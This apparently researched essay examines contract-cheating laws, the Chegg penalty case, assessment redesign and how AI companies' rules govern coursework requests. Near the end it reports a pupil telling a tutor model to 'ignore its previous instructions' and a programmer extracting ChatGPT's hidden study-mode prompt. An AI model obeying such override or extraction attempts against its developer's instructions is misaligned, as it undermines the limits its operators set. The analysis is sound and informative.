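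Essay mills kept advertising after England's ban took effect in 2022. In 2023, a company called EssayAid was advertising on TikTok, claiming to be registered in the United Kingdom and offering an essay within 24 hours. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* concludes that EssayAid was probably breaking the English law. The Advertising Standards Authority has challenged some essay-mill adverts as misleading, but its rulings usually carry no fine and only stop the company from running the same advert again.

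Ireland has the heaviest penalties of the four. QQI's *Prosecution of contract cheating* sets them out but mentions no convictions. Many mills reportedly closed or left after the Irish and Australian bans, so the threat of prosecution may have deterred some sellers. But a seller can appear to leave without losing many customers. After Austria passed its own ban in 2021, some German-language mills refused orders from Austrian email addresses, but a student could get round this by opening another email account.

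Australia gave its regulator, TEQSA, a budget and the power to seek Federal Court orders that make internet providers block a cheating site and search engines hide it. An order can also cover new addresses for the same site if TEQSA and the internet provider agree on them in writing, so a seller can't escape for long by changing its domain name.

TEQSA won its first blocking order in October 2021, against a mill probably based in India. It then agreed a procedure with the main internet providers for blocking sites without going to court. In 2022 it blocked 40 sites that together drew about half a million visits a month. That must have inconvenienced a lot of students, but TEQSA was monitoring about 600 sites, and nobody seems to have measured how many students switched to one of the others.

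The best evidence that the Australian law had some effect is a claim by Stuart Robert, then acting education minister. According to Education Career's *TEQSA set on pro cheaters*, he said that searches for cheating services had fallen by almost a quarter since TEQSA set up its integrity unit. He left the post before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain the drop. But students were also returning to campus and supervised exams, which could have reduced searches, and Robert was not a neutral source because he was praising his own government's law.

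### The case against Chegg

In 2021 and 2022, Australian students could pay Chegg roughly A$14 to A$29 a month for a subscription that let them post questions to a service called Expert Q&A. Experts engaged by Chegg's Indian subsidiary wrote the answers, which other subscribers could also read. The Federal Court judgment in *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (Lenehan, 2026) describes three occasions when Monash University students used the service for assessed work.

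One student uploaded a civil-engineering assignment on water surface profiles around 1 May 2022. An expert posted a handwritten answer within about a day, and the student handed in work containing the same errors. When Monash investigated, the student admitted relying on Chegg.

In another case, a student found answers on Chegg to two six-mark questions from a Python programming assignment and submitted them. A different subscriber had posted the questions, but this did not help Chegg, because TEQSA doesn't have to prove that a company supplied work to a particular student.

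The remaining task was a databases exam. The student uploaded screenshots of the questions on exam day, and an expert answered them in time for the student to submit the answers that day.

Chegg required subscribers to accept an honour code that banned cheating, and reminded them of it every time they posted a question. It also trained its experts to watch for words such as "exam", "test" and "quiz", and told them not to answer exam questions, but they answered them anyway. The honour code therefore didn't protect Chegg from liability, though the court counted Chegg's policies slightly in its favour when setting the penalty.

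The experts had good reason to suspect the questions were assessed. The engineering task was clearly marked as an assignment, and the programming and database questions showed how many marks each was worth. The Act covers work that someone "could reasonably" regard as a substantial part of an assessment, so a supplier can't escape liability just by saying it didn't realise the work was assessed.

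Lenehan also had to decide what "work" means, because the Act bans providing work to students without defining the word. Lenehan took it to mean the effort of solving a problem, calling this "intellectual labour", rather than the resulting answer. The Act refers to "undertaking" work, which suggests doing something, and Parliament wanted to stop people from doing students' assessments for them. A definition based on the product could also lead to pointless arguments about whether the supplier had produced anything that counted. On Lenehan's reading, a company that solves the problem should be liable even if the student rewrites the solution.

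Nobody fully tested these points in court, because Chegg admitted all three contraventions and the two sides agreed on the penalty before the hearing. The judge still had to be satisfied that the admissions were accurate and the penalty appropriate, but no lawyer argued that Chegg had acted lawfully. Lenehan also accepted that Chegg would have broken the law under either meaning of "work".

The A$500,000 penalty was less than a third of the maximum of A$1,665,000, and Chegg also had to pay A$150,000 towards TEQSA's costs. There was no evidence that Chegg had broken the law deliberately or that its senior managers knew. Lenehan thought the penalty would "sting" because it was large compared with Chegg's Australian revenue of about US$2.2 million in 2025. The penalty was only about 0.1% of Chegg's worldwide revenue.

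TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws* calls the judgment an Australian first. The case also shows how slowly such a law works. TEQSA sued in October 2024 and won in March 2026, almost four years after the last of the three answers. Monash, not TEQSA, discovered the cheating. The case dealt with three students, while Chegg had about 117,000 Australian subscribers in 2022.

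### Could the laws cover AI companies?

*AI providers as criminal essay mills* argues that the English and Australian laws may already apply to general-purpose AI assistants. Both laws define the banned service by what it does for the student, not by how the company advertises it, so an assistant that writes an essay on request seems to fit. The laws don't require the company to intend for anyone to cheat, and terms of use that forbid cheating may not protect it.

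Offering the assistant free of charge may not protect a company either. The English offence covers anyone acting in the course of business, which may include a company that gives a service away for commercial reasons. England exempts material that is generally available without payment, such as a free study guide, but an assistant usually writes a new answer for each user, so the exemption may not apply.

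The Chegg case strengthens this argument in some ways. A student who pastes an assignment into a chatbot often includes the same cues that Chegg's experts saw, such as the title and the marks for each question. AI companies' rules against academic dishonesty also resemble the honour code that failed to protect Chegg in that case.

But Lenehan's definition of "work" gives AI companies a new defence. If "work" means intellectual labour, a company could argue that nobody did any, since no employee read the question or wrote any of the answer. The court could treat the labour of Chegg's experts as Chegg's because they were people acting under its instructions. An AI model is not a person and can't be a company's agent in the ordinary legal sense.

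TEQSA could reply that writing an essay is intellectual labour whether a person or a machine does it. Lenehan chose the definition partly to avoid a narrow reading that would defeat the law's purpose, so it would be odd if that definition excluded the largest suppliers. TEQSA could also ask a later court to adopt the other meaning, under which a finished AI essay would more clearly count as "work". The court might be more willing to reconsider because Chegg never contested the point.

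In England, AI companies accused of providing cheating services have a defence, so the offence is less strict than *AI providers as criminal essay mills* suggests by calling it "purely a strict liability offence". A company is not guilty if it proves that it did not know, and could not with reasonable diligence have known, one of three things: that the student might use the material in the assignment, that the student had to do the assignment personally, or that the course didn't permit the help. The third is probably the easiest for an AI company to prove, because courses have different rules on AI and students rarely mention them when asking for help. An essay mill would struggle to prove it, because few courses permit students to submit bought essays.

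New Zealand's law probably doesn't cover AI assistants, since a company that offers one to everybody is unlikely to intend to give particular students an unfair advantage. Irish law is harder to judge. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* interprets the Irish offence that requires no intent as aimed mainly at people who sit exams for others, but the offence also covers doing an assignment "in whole or in part" in the student's place, which could describe much of what an AI assistant does.

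No court has decided whether any of these laws applies to a general-purpose AI assistant. Services that sell AI essays directly to students are easier targets. In 2023 one of them, Phrasly, published a guide to getting past Turnitin and offered refunds to customers whose text was flagged by a detector. But many such services seem to be little more than a website built on another company's model, so a student could often get the same essay from a general-purpose assistant.

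*AI providers as criminal essay mills* proposes exempting general AI companies that take certain precautions, rather than prosecuting them. It argues that prosecution wouldn't deter students, and that governments keen to attract AI investment are unlikely to treat the companies as criminals. One precaution would be to mark AI text with a hidden statistical pattern. Another would be to let universities register exam questions with the companies, which would keep any answers their models gave for a limited time so that staff could compare them with students' work.

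If companies kept the answers, investigators could compare a student's text with an original, which AI detectors cannot do. But this would work only for questions that universities had registered, and only if students used a participating company. A student with a capable enough computer can download an open model and run it without any company keeping a record.

### Why cheating services lost customers

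Chegg's decline was steep both in Australia and worldwide, according to figures in the judgment.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers worldwide | 8.1 million | 2.87 million | −65% |
| Subscribers in Australia | 117,216 | 33,140 (at the time of the case) | −72% |
| Revenue worldwide | US$729 million | US$330 million | −55% |
| Revenue in Australia | US$8.8 million | US$2.2 million | −75% |

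The law may have had a small effect in Australia, where the fall was steeper. If Australian subscriptions had fallen at the worldwide rate, Chegg would have kept about 41,500 subscribers there instead of 33,140. The law or the lawsuit might explain the difference of about 8,400, but so might other factors, such as Australian students taking up AI faster. Even if the law had driven away all 84,000 Australians who left, they would account for less than 2% of the subscribers Chegg lost worldwide.

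The timing of the laws also doesn't match the fall that began after 2022. Australia's ban had been in force for more than a year when Chegg gave the three illegal answers, and the penalty came only after most of the customers had left. Many of the American state laws are decades old, so they can't easily explain the fall either.

The 44 Spanish sites that Comas Forgas and colleagues tracked also lost search traffic from 2023. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* doesn't describe a ban in Spain, so this fall seems to have happened without a law like those in Australia or England. In England, the effects of the law and ChatGPT are harder to separate because the ban took effect in June 2022, only five months before ChatGPT's release. But the English law probably didn't scare many sellers away, since there are no known prosecutions under it.

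AI is the most likely main cause of Chegg's losses. Chegg's customers paid every month and sometimes waited a day for an answer that a chatbot could soon provide free in seconds. The judgment doesn't give a reason for the losses, though, and the end of remote exams probably also reduced demand. Students who stopped paying for answers didn't necessarily start doing their own work. Some probably moved to the AI writing services whose growth Carrigan discusses.

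## Does redesigning assessment work?

Redesigning an assignment helps most when staff watch the student do at least part of it. At a large university in Texas, A grades became more common after ChatGPT's release in courses with a lot of writing and coding, mostly those where homework counted for much of the grade. By then, essay mills had been selling answers to "authentic" assignments for years, although many universities had hoped they would deter cheating.

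This fits the prediction that redesign works mainly where staff can observe the student. Even with supervision, though, Australian students admitted to cheating in exams slightly more often than in essays, and students who face regular exams still skip the practice that would prepare them. Universities have plenty of advice on staged drafts, assignments that require AI, and scales that state how much AI a student may use, but almost no measurements of whether these work.

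### Which assignments do students outsource?

For years, experts advised universities to prevent contract cheating by setting better assignments. There was still no evidence that this worked when Australia's Office for Learning and Teaching commissioned a large project to find out. The experts most favoured authentic assessment, which gives students tasks like those they will meet at work. For example, an accounting student might write a memo to shareholders instead of an essay on accounting standards.

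*Contract cheating and assessment design* (Bretag, Harper and colleagues, 2019) used the project's student survey, described earlier, to compare how likely contract cheating was across 13 types of task. The publisher's summary, *Educators need more resources to tackle contract cheating in universities*, gives some of the results.

| Type of task | Students who thought contract cheating likely |
|---|---|
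| Counts for a large part of the grade, or has a short deadline | About a third |
| Requires research, analysis and thinking skills | 19% |
| Has no right or wrong answer | 15% |
| Integrates knowledge and skills | 14% |
| Develops professional skills | 10% |
| Oral explanation of written work, in-class task, personalised task, or reflection on a work placement | Lowest of the 13 types |

The summary concludes that authentic assessment isn't a reliable defence, but the figures are more favourable than that. Students thought cheating was about half as likely for professional tasks as for research tasks. These figures are only students' opinions about what is likely, however, and students who had cheated gave higher estimates for every type of task.

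The result for short deadlines is more useful, because some teachers had hoped they would stop students from ordering essays. Short deadlines also leave students little time to write their own. Students didn't see splitting the grade into many small tasks as a safeguard either, ranking it third for likely outsourcing, according to The Conversation's *Doing away with essays won't necessarily stop students cheating*.

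Ellis, van Haeringen and colleagues (2020) examined 221 orders placed with essay-writing websites and 198 assignments in which universities had detected contract cheating. They checked each task for five features of authentic assessment, such as complexity, real-world impact and fidelity to professional work. Students had outsourced tasks with all five features, as well as tasks with some or none.

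Authentic tasks don't stop contract cheating, but they could still reduce it. Suppose half the tasks at a university are authentic, but only a fifth of the orders are for authentic tasks. Students would be outsourcing both kinds, as Ellis and colleagues found, but authentic tasks only a quarter as often as the others. Researchers can't calculate these rates from orders alone; they also need to know how many tasks of each kind teachers set.

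*Detecting contract cheating* (2021), by Harper, Bretag and Rundle, compared the cheating that students admitted with the cheating that staff detected. Students most often admitted to cheating in exams, especially multiple-choice ones, with essays and reports slightly behind, but staff mostly caught cheating in written assignments. According to Times Higher Education's *Cheats ‘exploiting false sense of security’ in exams* (2020), seven of the ten most common kinds of cheating among students involved help in exams, while all ten of the kinds that staff detected most often involved assignments.

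A university that judged its assignments by detected cases would therefore conclude, probably wrongly, that its exams were free of cheating. But these results don't show that exams are worse than essays, because the survey counts a student who copied two multiple-choice answers from a neighbour the same as one who bought a whole essay. The first student's grade still mostly reflects her own knowledge.

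The four tasks that students considered "safest" are not all safe now that students have AI. In 2016, a ghostwriter would have struggled to write a personal reflection on a hospital placement because he had never met the student. An AI assistant can write one from a few details and invent the rest. An in-class task or an oral explanation is harder to outsource because the student has to be there.

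### Changing the task or only the rules

Many universities have responded to AI by telling students how much of it they may use. Some label assignments red, amber or green. Others use the AI Assessment Scale, whose five levels run from no AI to unrestricted use, or ask students to declare how they used AI.

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call these changes "discursive", meaning that they consist only of instructions that students can ignore, such as being told to plan an essay without AI. A "structural" change alters the task itself, for example by having students write the plan by hand in a seminar, so that it works whether or not they obey.

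The traffic-light labels seem authoritative because they resemble real traffic lights, which police and cameras enforce. A red label on a take-home essay has no comparable enforcement. Corbin and colleagues say this creates an "enforcement illusion", in which staff believe they have secured an assessment because they have published a rule about it.

Carrigan (2026) argues in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* that such rules depend on three assumptions: students understand the categories, they choose to comply, and their compliance can be checked. The first is doubtful, since Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* cites research in which students were widely confused about acceptable AI use and made up their own ethical rules. Checking is also difficult, because a teacher who allows AI for planning but not for drafting can't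 tell from the finished essay where the student stopped using it.

Carrigan, a sociologist who has run a large postgraduate programme, thinks the paper goes too far. If most students want to learn and follow the rules, clear rules help them do both. Such rules also get teachers and students talking about AI, and make it easier to say exactly what a student did wrong when there is other evidence against her.

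Carrigan is probably right about the students who want to comply, since they need to know which uses of AI count as cheating. But a rule that mainly affects honest students also puts them at a disadvantage. If two students are assigned a "no AI" essay and only one obeys, the other may get the better grade. Neither Corbin and colleagues nor Carrigan measured how a scale affects cheating, so the cases for and against scales both rest on argument.

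Staff can also apply rules unfairly. *The perfect storm*, a report on AI and assessment in higher education, found that institutions varied widely, as did departments and courses within them, including in how they treated students who used AI.

### Grades where homework counts

Grades provide the best evidence about which assessments AI has undermined. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) studied more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, covering every autumn from 2018 to 2025. He used syllabuses, which Texas law requires public universities to post, to calculate the share of each course's tasks that involved writing or coding just before ChatGPT's release. He then compared how grades changed in courses with higher and lower shares.

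The main result is that the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in courses with none. In the average course, only 24% of tasks were of this kind, which implies a rise of about 3 points (0.24 × 13). The average share of As rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025, so AI could account for most of the increase if it had no effect on courses without writing or coding.

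Learning more with AI's help doesn't seem to explain students' higher grades, because grades should then also have risen in writing-heavy courses that relied on exams. Chirikov divided the courses at the median, where homework and other take-home work made up 30% of the grade. In courses below the median, the estimated effect of writing and coding on the share of As was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The effect was 16 points larger in courses above the median, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 29 points.

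In about half of the courses, between 6% and 36% of the tasks involved writing or coding. If a course at 6% and a course at 36% both rely heavily on homework, the share of As should have risen about 5 percentage points more in the second. The difference should be about half a point if both rely on exams.

Chirikov concludes that AI was doing students' homework for them. That is the most likely explanation, but grading practices could also have contributed. Some teachers grade on a curve, giving a fixed share of As however good the work is. If curves are more common in exam-heavy courses, grades there would have stayed flat even if students had learned more.

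A study of an Israeli university supports the same conclusion. Chirikov reports that Hausman and colleagues compared the same students' grades across courses and found that AI raised grades and narrowed the gaps between them where students were assessed at home.

Neither study tested a redesign. The Texas courses with little homework already relied on other assessments in 2022, and their teachers may differ in many ways from those who assign a lot. The results suggest that grades from supervised work have lost less of their value as a measure of what students know. They don't show how switching a homework-heavy course to exams would affect learning.

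### Supervised exams

Supervision seems to stop most students from using AI during a test, judging by the American maths placement test. Only unsupervised students there got faster at problems they could paste into a chatbot.

Exams do less to make students practise. Monthly exams didn't stop the Chinese pupils in Strömberg's study from using AI to rush through their homework, and the MIT students who copied theirs also knew an exam was coming. So an exam can accurately measure what a student failed to learn without motivating her to learn it. A teacher could use an early, low-stakes test to show students what they haven't learned while they still have time to learn it, though these studies didn't test this.

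Supervision is also getting harder. The University of Sydney says staff must now be able to restrict wearable devices, including smart glasses, rings and earpieces. A student with a small camera and an earpiece could use AI in the exam hall. Harper and colleagues' survey suggests staff already missed much simpler methods. Harper told Times Higher Education that dental students had smuggled fake teeth into practical exams.

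### Fifteen minutes with each student

An oral examiner can ask a student to defend a claim, explain a source or apply an idea to a new case, which tests some of what an essay is meant to test. Teachers can also still set long written assignments, since the examiner can question students about what they submit.

Oral exams take a lot of staff time. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 staff hours, not counting time to prepare questions. Allowing five minutes between students to write notes and call in the next one brings the total to about 67 hours. A second examiner would make the marking fairer but double the total to about 133 hours.

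Whether a department can afford that depends on whether the oral replaces written marking or adds to it. If a marker spends 20 minutes on each essay, 200 essays also take about 67 hours, so replacing written marking with a single-examiner oral would take about the same staff time. If the examiner has to read each essay first, most of the marking time remains and the oral adds to it. A department could save money by examining a random fifth of the class, or 40 students, which takes 10 hours of questioning. Every student would have to prepare, but the university would check only those 40.

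Researchers have rarely measured how well oral assessments work. Students thought oral explanations were among the tasks least likely to involve contract cheating. Harper and colleagues found low rates of detected cheating in oral exams, but thought staff were missing some of it. Bretag told Times Higher Education that a student giving a presentation may have had someone else do the research, write the notes and make the slides. Lecturers often put a student's wooden delivery down to nerves. Follow-up questions should reveal more than a prepared talk, if the examiner is willing to fail a student who can't answer them.

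An oral exam also has to take place in person. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR*, a short guide to AI and assessment, includes online oral exams among the formats that AI puts at risk. A student on a video call can read answers from her screen or use software that imitates her face and voice.

Oral assessments can disadvantage students working in a second language, but unlike a detector score, they at least let a student show what she knows. Recording the assessment would give her evidence for an appeal.

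### Staged drafts and tasks that require AI

Some teachers ask for a plan, notes on the sources and a draft before the final essay. The teaching centre at Duke Kunshan University recommends this, along with reflective commentaries and oral explanations, to make it harder for AI to replace the student entirely. The centre does not report any measurements of whether this works.

Unsupervised stages offer little security, because an AI assistant can write a rough plan and an imperfect draft as easily as a polished essay. According to Northeastern's guide, some AI browsers can even complete assignments inside a university's learning platform without the student doing anything.

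Staged drafts may still help by getting students to start earlier. At MIT, the students who copied the most also left their homework until late. A student who has to submit a plan in week four is less likely to have nothing written in week ten, and a teacher who reads the plan can help while there is still time to improve the work. But every graded stage is another deadline, and students thought that a series of small graded tasks would attract more cheating than most other types of assessment.

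Carrigan likes assessment based on the process of writing but doubts it can work for large classes. Staff would have to use digital platforms to keep up, and these bring back the security problem. He thinks process-based assessment needs small classes, enough teachers and stable relationships between them and their students. His view fits the fall in copying at MIT once physics students had more contact with staff.

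Other teachers require students to use AI. A student might have a chatbot answer a question, then check its sources, correct its mistakes and explain where she rejected its answer. This teaches a skill that many graduates will need, and nobody breaks a rule by using AI. But a student can ask the chatbot to criticise its own answer and write her reflection on how she used it.

Duke Kunshan University's *Rethinking a Scaffolded Research Paper in the Age of GenAI* describes one teacher's experience. The teacher writes that if a paper can earn high marks for tidy prose and familiar arguments, AI can match or beat that standard with little effort. The teacher kept the research paper but rewarded clear definitions, comparisons with alternative explanations, honesty about the limits of measurement, and consistency between stages. These are sensible things to reward, but current models can produce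 most of them too. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can say whether students learned more.

Requiring students to use AI may also favour those who can pay for better models. A university can reduce that problem by buying everyone the same tool.

### Sydney's secure and open assessments

The University of Sydney has built the distinction between enforceable and unenforceable rules into its policy. It announced that it would allow AI by default from the first semester of 2025, except in exams and tests or where teachers chose otherwise (University of Sydney, 2024). From the second semester, it would sort assessments into "secure" and "open" types.

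Secure assessment means supervised work done in person, such as an exam, an oral, a practical test or a work placement. The examiner decides whether students may use AI in it. All other assessment is open, and the University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* states that AI "cannot be banned, restricted, or controlled" there. A teacher who wants students to write an essay without AI therefore has to supervise the writing.

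A single project can combine open and secure tasks. A student might use AI to prepare a presentation as the open task, which lets her practise with the tools. She could then answer questions about it in a secure task, so that assessors can see what she understands.

The university plans its secure assessments across a whole degree because securing every task would cost too much and intrude on students. In 2024, it had about 30,000 assessments and more than 2.2 million submissions. A 15-minute oral for each submission would take 550,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 300 staff. Students sat about 220,000 exams and 67,000 in-semester tests that year, together about 13% of the number of submissions.

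The University of Sydney was still carrying out the change in 2026. Its *Navigating AI in Higher Education* set aside 2025 for mapping where each degree had secure assessments, and 2026 for redesigning them. By the end of 2026, the university intended to be able to show how every route through every degree met national standards. This is harder for online degrees, which will probably all need some in-person assessment by 2027, perhaps at exam centres or short residential courses.

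The system is coherent, but its published plans and rules contain no results on cheating or learning. Calling an assessment open doesn't make it useful. Corbin and colleagues warn that if a university relabels an old take-home essay as open without changing it, the "enforcement illusion" remains. The mark would still appear to measure something it no longer measures.

### What the Australian regulator expects

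Australia's regulator, TEQSA, takes a similar view. Its *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls detecting AI use in assessments with certainty "all but impossible". It adds that allowing any AI in a task usually means allowing it for the whole task, which is a serious problem for the middle levels of an AI-use scale.

The guidance describes three ways to organise secure assessment. A university can plan it across a whole degree, put at least one secure task in every course, or combine the two. Planning across a degree should eventually need fewer secure tasks, but departments have to coordinate. It also suits a fixed programme such as medicine better than a degree with many options. Securing every course is quicker to introduce and lets teachers design their own tasks, but it takes more supervision and administration, and dozens of teachers each have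 to get security right.

These are expert judgements, and TEQSA gives no figures for cost or cheating. Liu co-wrote *Talk is cheap* and an early account of Sydney's approach, and he and Dawson are both core authors of TEQSA's guidance. The agreement among these sources is therefore weaker support than it would be from three independent groups.

Universities have a legal duty to show that students have met the learning outcomes of their degrees, but they don't have to follow this guidance. The University of New England noted that, contrary to expectations, the guidance was not a formal regulatory statement. TEQSA had announced in May 2025 that it would move from educating universities about AI to regulating how they manage it, starting in 2026. In late November 2026, the government introduced a bill that would widen TEQSA's general powers and increase its fines, according to *TEQSA reform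 legislation* (Norton, 2026). Submissions to a Senate inquiry on the bill are due in January 2027.

English universities also want clearer guidance. They asked their regulator, the Office for Students, how its existing conditions apply to AI, and in November 2026 it responded with *Artificial intelligence in higher education*, a guide to effective practice.

### What happens to the long essay?

Universities that rely on assessment they can supervise may end up with little except timed exams. These favour students who recall facts and write quickly. They leave no time to search for sources, change one's mind or rewrite a weak argument, which are among the main reasons for setting essays. TEQSA warns that universities may return to exams because exams are familiar, which would reduce the variety of assessment and worsen existing inequities. For example, a student whose disability slows her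 writing may know as much as her classmates but show less of it in a two-hour exam.

Sydney replies that only some assessments need to be secure. Essays can stay in a course as open tasks that help students learn, while a few exams, orals and practical tests certify what students can do. Before ChatGPT, Bretag and Harper made the related argument that teachers should design assignments for learning because no one can design contract cheating out of a course.

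Deciding how much the open essay should count is difficult. Suppose it makes up 60% of the grade and a secure exam makes up the other 40%, and students must pass the exam to pass the course. A student who barely passes the exam with 52 and submits an AI-written essay worth 90 gets about 75 overall. The exam requirement prevents her from passing without knowing anything, but AI can still lift her grade well above what she showed under supervision.

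If the essay counts for nothing, AI can't inflate the grade, but a busy student has less reason to write it. It may be better to keep the essay and give most of the marks for a short oral exam about it. The student could use whatever help she liked, but she would need to understand the argument well enough to defend it. This takes staff time, so a university might reserve it for one or two major essays a year.

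Even then, a student can learn to defend an essay she didn't write. The oral exam would test her understanding of the argument, but she would still have missed the practice of building one. In an open task, the university doesn't control how she uses AI, so how much practice she gets depends on what she asks the assistant for and how it responds.

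## How do AI assistants respond to coursework today?

AI companies' published rules mostly favour writing an essay when a student asks for one. OpenAI lets its models object to a request that isn't in the user's interest, but leaves the final decision to the user. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to consider whether the user would, on reflection, be happy to rely on it. Both companies also offer study modes, which guide the user with questions and hints, but adults have to choose these modes and can leave them at any time. The students who most want to outsource an essay are therefore probably the least likely to use them.

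### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, barred the assistant from refusing a request unless a higher-ranking rule required it. It also barred the assistant from enforcing laws or morality, so reporting a student to her university would have broken the rules.

The assistant could still object. OpenAI compared it to a conscientious employee, who may "politely push back" when a request runs against the user's best interests but respects her final decision. With coursework, the assistant might tell a student that she would learn more by writing the essay herself, then write it for her if she still wanted it.

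In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value seems to favour teaching the student, but OpenAI calls another value, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach, and the student may want a finished essay by morning.

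*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance that the model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked. They might realise that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

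OpenAI's other example in that passage is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The sender usually finds out quickly that it was a mistake, but a student who gets a good mark for an AI-written essay may never find out that outsourcing it was a mistake. A request for an essay is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

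OpenAI also wants the model to use past conversations and memories as evidence of what a user wants. If a student said last week that she wanted to become a better writer, that is a reason for the model to offer comments on her draft before offering to write a draft for her. But the model isn't supposed to generalise too far from this evidence, since the same student may now want help with a newsletter for her football club.

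OpenAI's rules describe how it wants its models to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules, which are defaults, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow them. In the Middlebury experiment, which used a 2024 model, ChatGPT wrote much of the first essay for some students.

### Rules for students and rules for models

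AI companies also have rules for their users. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using its services for academic dishonesty. Such a rule applies to students, but it doesn't necessarily make the model refuse to write their essays.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods so that he can look out for them. OpenAI wants the model to answer. If someone misuses the answer, OpenAI regards that as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may take action against the user's account. By the same reasoning, a student who submits an AI-written essay as her own is at fault, not the model. OpenAI would rarely find out, though, because she submits the essay to her university.

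Anthropic treats the problem as one of reliance in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may want the code and not a programming lesson. It is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

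Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two approaches seem to handle coursework in much the same way, because both require the model to look for evidence of what the student really wants. Students rarely provide much. "Write 1,500 words on the causes of the Irish famine" sounds like an assignment, and taking a history course is some evidence of wanting to learn history, but many students take a course because their degree requires it.

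### A tutor that won't give in

In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a developer has built a maths tutor and told the model to give a ninth-grade pupil hints instead of answers. The problem is to find the dimensions of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. The pupil tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and solve the problem step by step.

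When a student asks for help with a word problem, OpenAI wants the model to reply that they will solve it together, and to ask her how she might turn the description into an equation. In the example of a bad reply, the model starts by letting *w* stand for the width. Even that step does part of her work for her, since a beginner may find setting up the equation harder than solving it.

A good tutor could lead her through the whole problem this way. It might ask her to name the unknown width, then to write the length as *w* + 3, and then to use the area:

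w(w + 3) = 40, so w² + 3w − 40 = 0, so (w − 5)(w + 8) = 0

She gets two possible widths, 5 and −8. The tutor could ask which one makes sense for a garden, leaving her to work out that it measures 5 metres by 8.

OpenAI uses the example to show that its own rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. The tutor withholds the solution because the developer told it to, not because the problem is homework. If the pupil pastes the same problem into ordinary ChatGPT and asks for the solution, the model should normally provide it, because no developer has told it to give only hints.

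A school can set up an AI tutor that gives only hints, like the one that prevented nearly all the learning loss in Bastani's experiment. But a pupil with another chatbot on her phone can still get the answer from it.

### How study modes work

In 2025 the main AI companies began to offer similar tutoring to anyone. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April, OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google added guided learning to Gemini in August.

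At its launch, ChatGPT's study mode was the ordinary model with extra instructions that users didn't normally see. The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print them. Under these instructions, the model was to find out what the student already knew, build on it, guide her with questions and check that she had understood. If she uploaded a maths problem, the model was not to solve it in its first reply, but to go through it one step at a time, asking a single question at each step and waiting for her answer. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*, study mode might also refuse to answer directly until she showed that she understood.

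Study mode also prompts students to think about their own understanding and uses scaffolding, which is temporary support that the tutor removes as the learner improves. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that its early evaluation of tools like study mode showed promising gains in student performance, but the announcement gives no figures. Bassner's step-by-step tutor did not beat ordinary ChatGPT, which is a reason for caution.

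In 2025, students had to find ChatGPT's study mode in a menu and could switch it off at any time. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* pointed out that the mode wouldn't stop students from cheating, because they would have to choose not to cheat.

In April 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of about 575,000 conversations about coursework from accounts with university email addresses. In roughly 47% of them, the student wanted an answer or finished text with little back-and-forth. Some of those requests were harmless, since a student who has forgotten a definition also wants a quick answer. The sample was also unusual, because computer science students accounted for more than a third of the conversations.

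### Study mode by default for teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI made study mode more prominent, but only for teenagers. It launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17, and automatically moves users into it if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. When a teenager seems to be trying to take a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can show a reminder and direct them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Study Hours", when study mode is on by default.

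Study Hours may be the more useful of the two features because it lets a student decide in advance how ChatGPT will respond. If she has to choose study mode each time, she makes that choice when she is tired, behind and most tempted by a quick answer.

The reminders work only if ChatGPT can recognise when a teenager is taking a shortcut, which often isn't clear from her message. A pupil who pastes in an equation may be doing homework, revising for a test or checking an answer she has already worked out. OpenAI doesn't report how often the reminders appear when they shouldn't or fail to appear when they should. In its announcement, it also doesn't report how many people choose study mode or how long they stay in it.

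Most university students are adults, so they don't get these defaults. A student whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can verify her age to have the teen protections removed, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). Most of the research on contract cheating is about university students, who still get study mode only if they choose it.

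Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* reports a mixed account from two early users. Annie, an 11th-grade student in Alabama, used the chatbot to study Spanish. It started with basics such as conjugating verbs to find out her level, then gave her practice problems and pointed out patterns that would help her remember the rules. But in long conversations it sometimes seemed to stop teaching her the way she had asked, and its replies got shorter.

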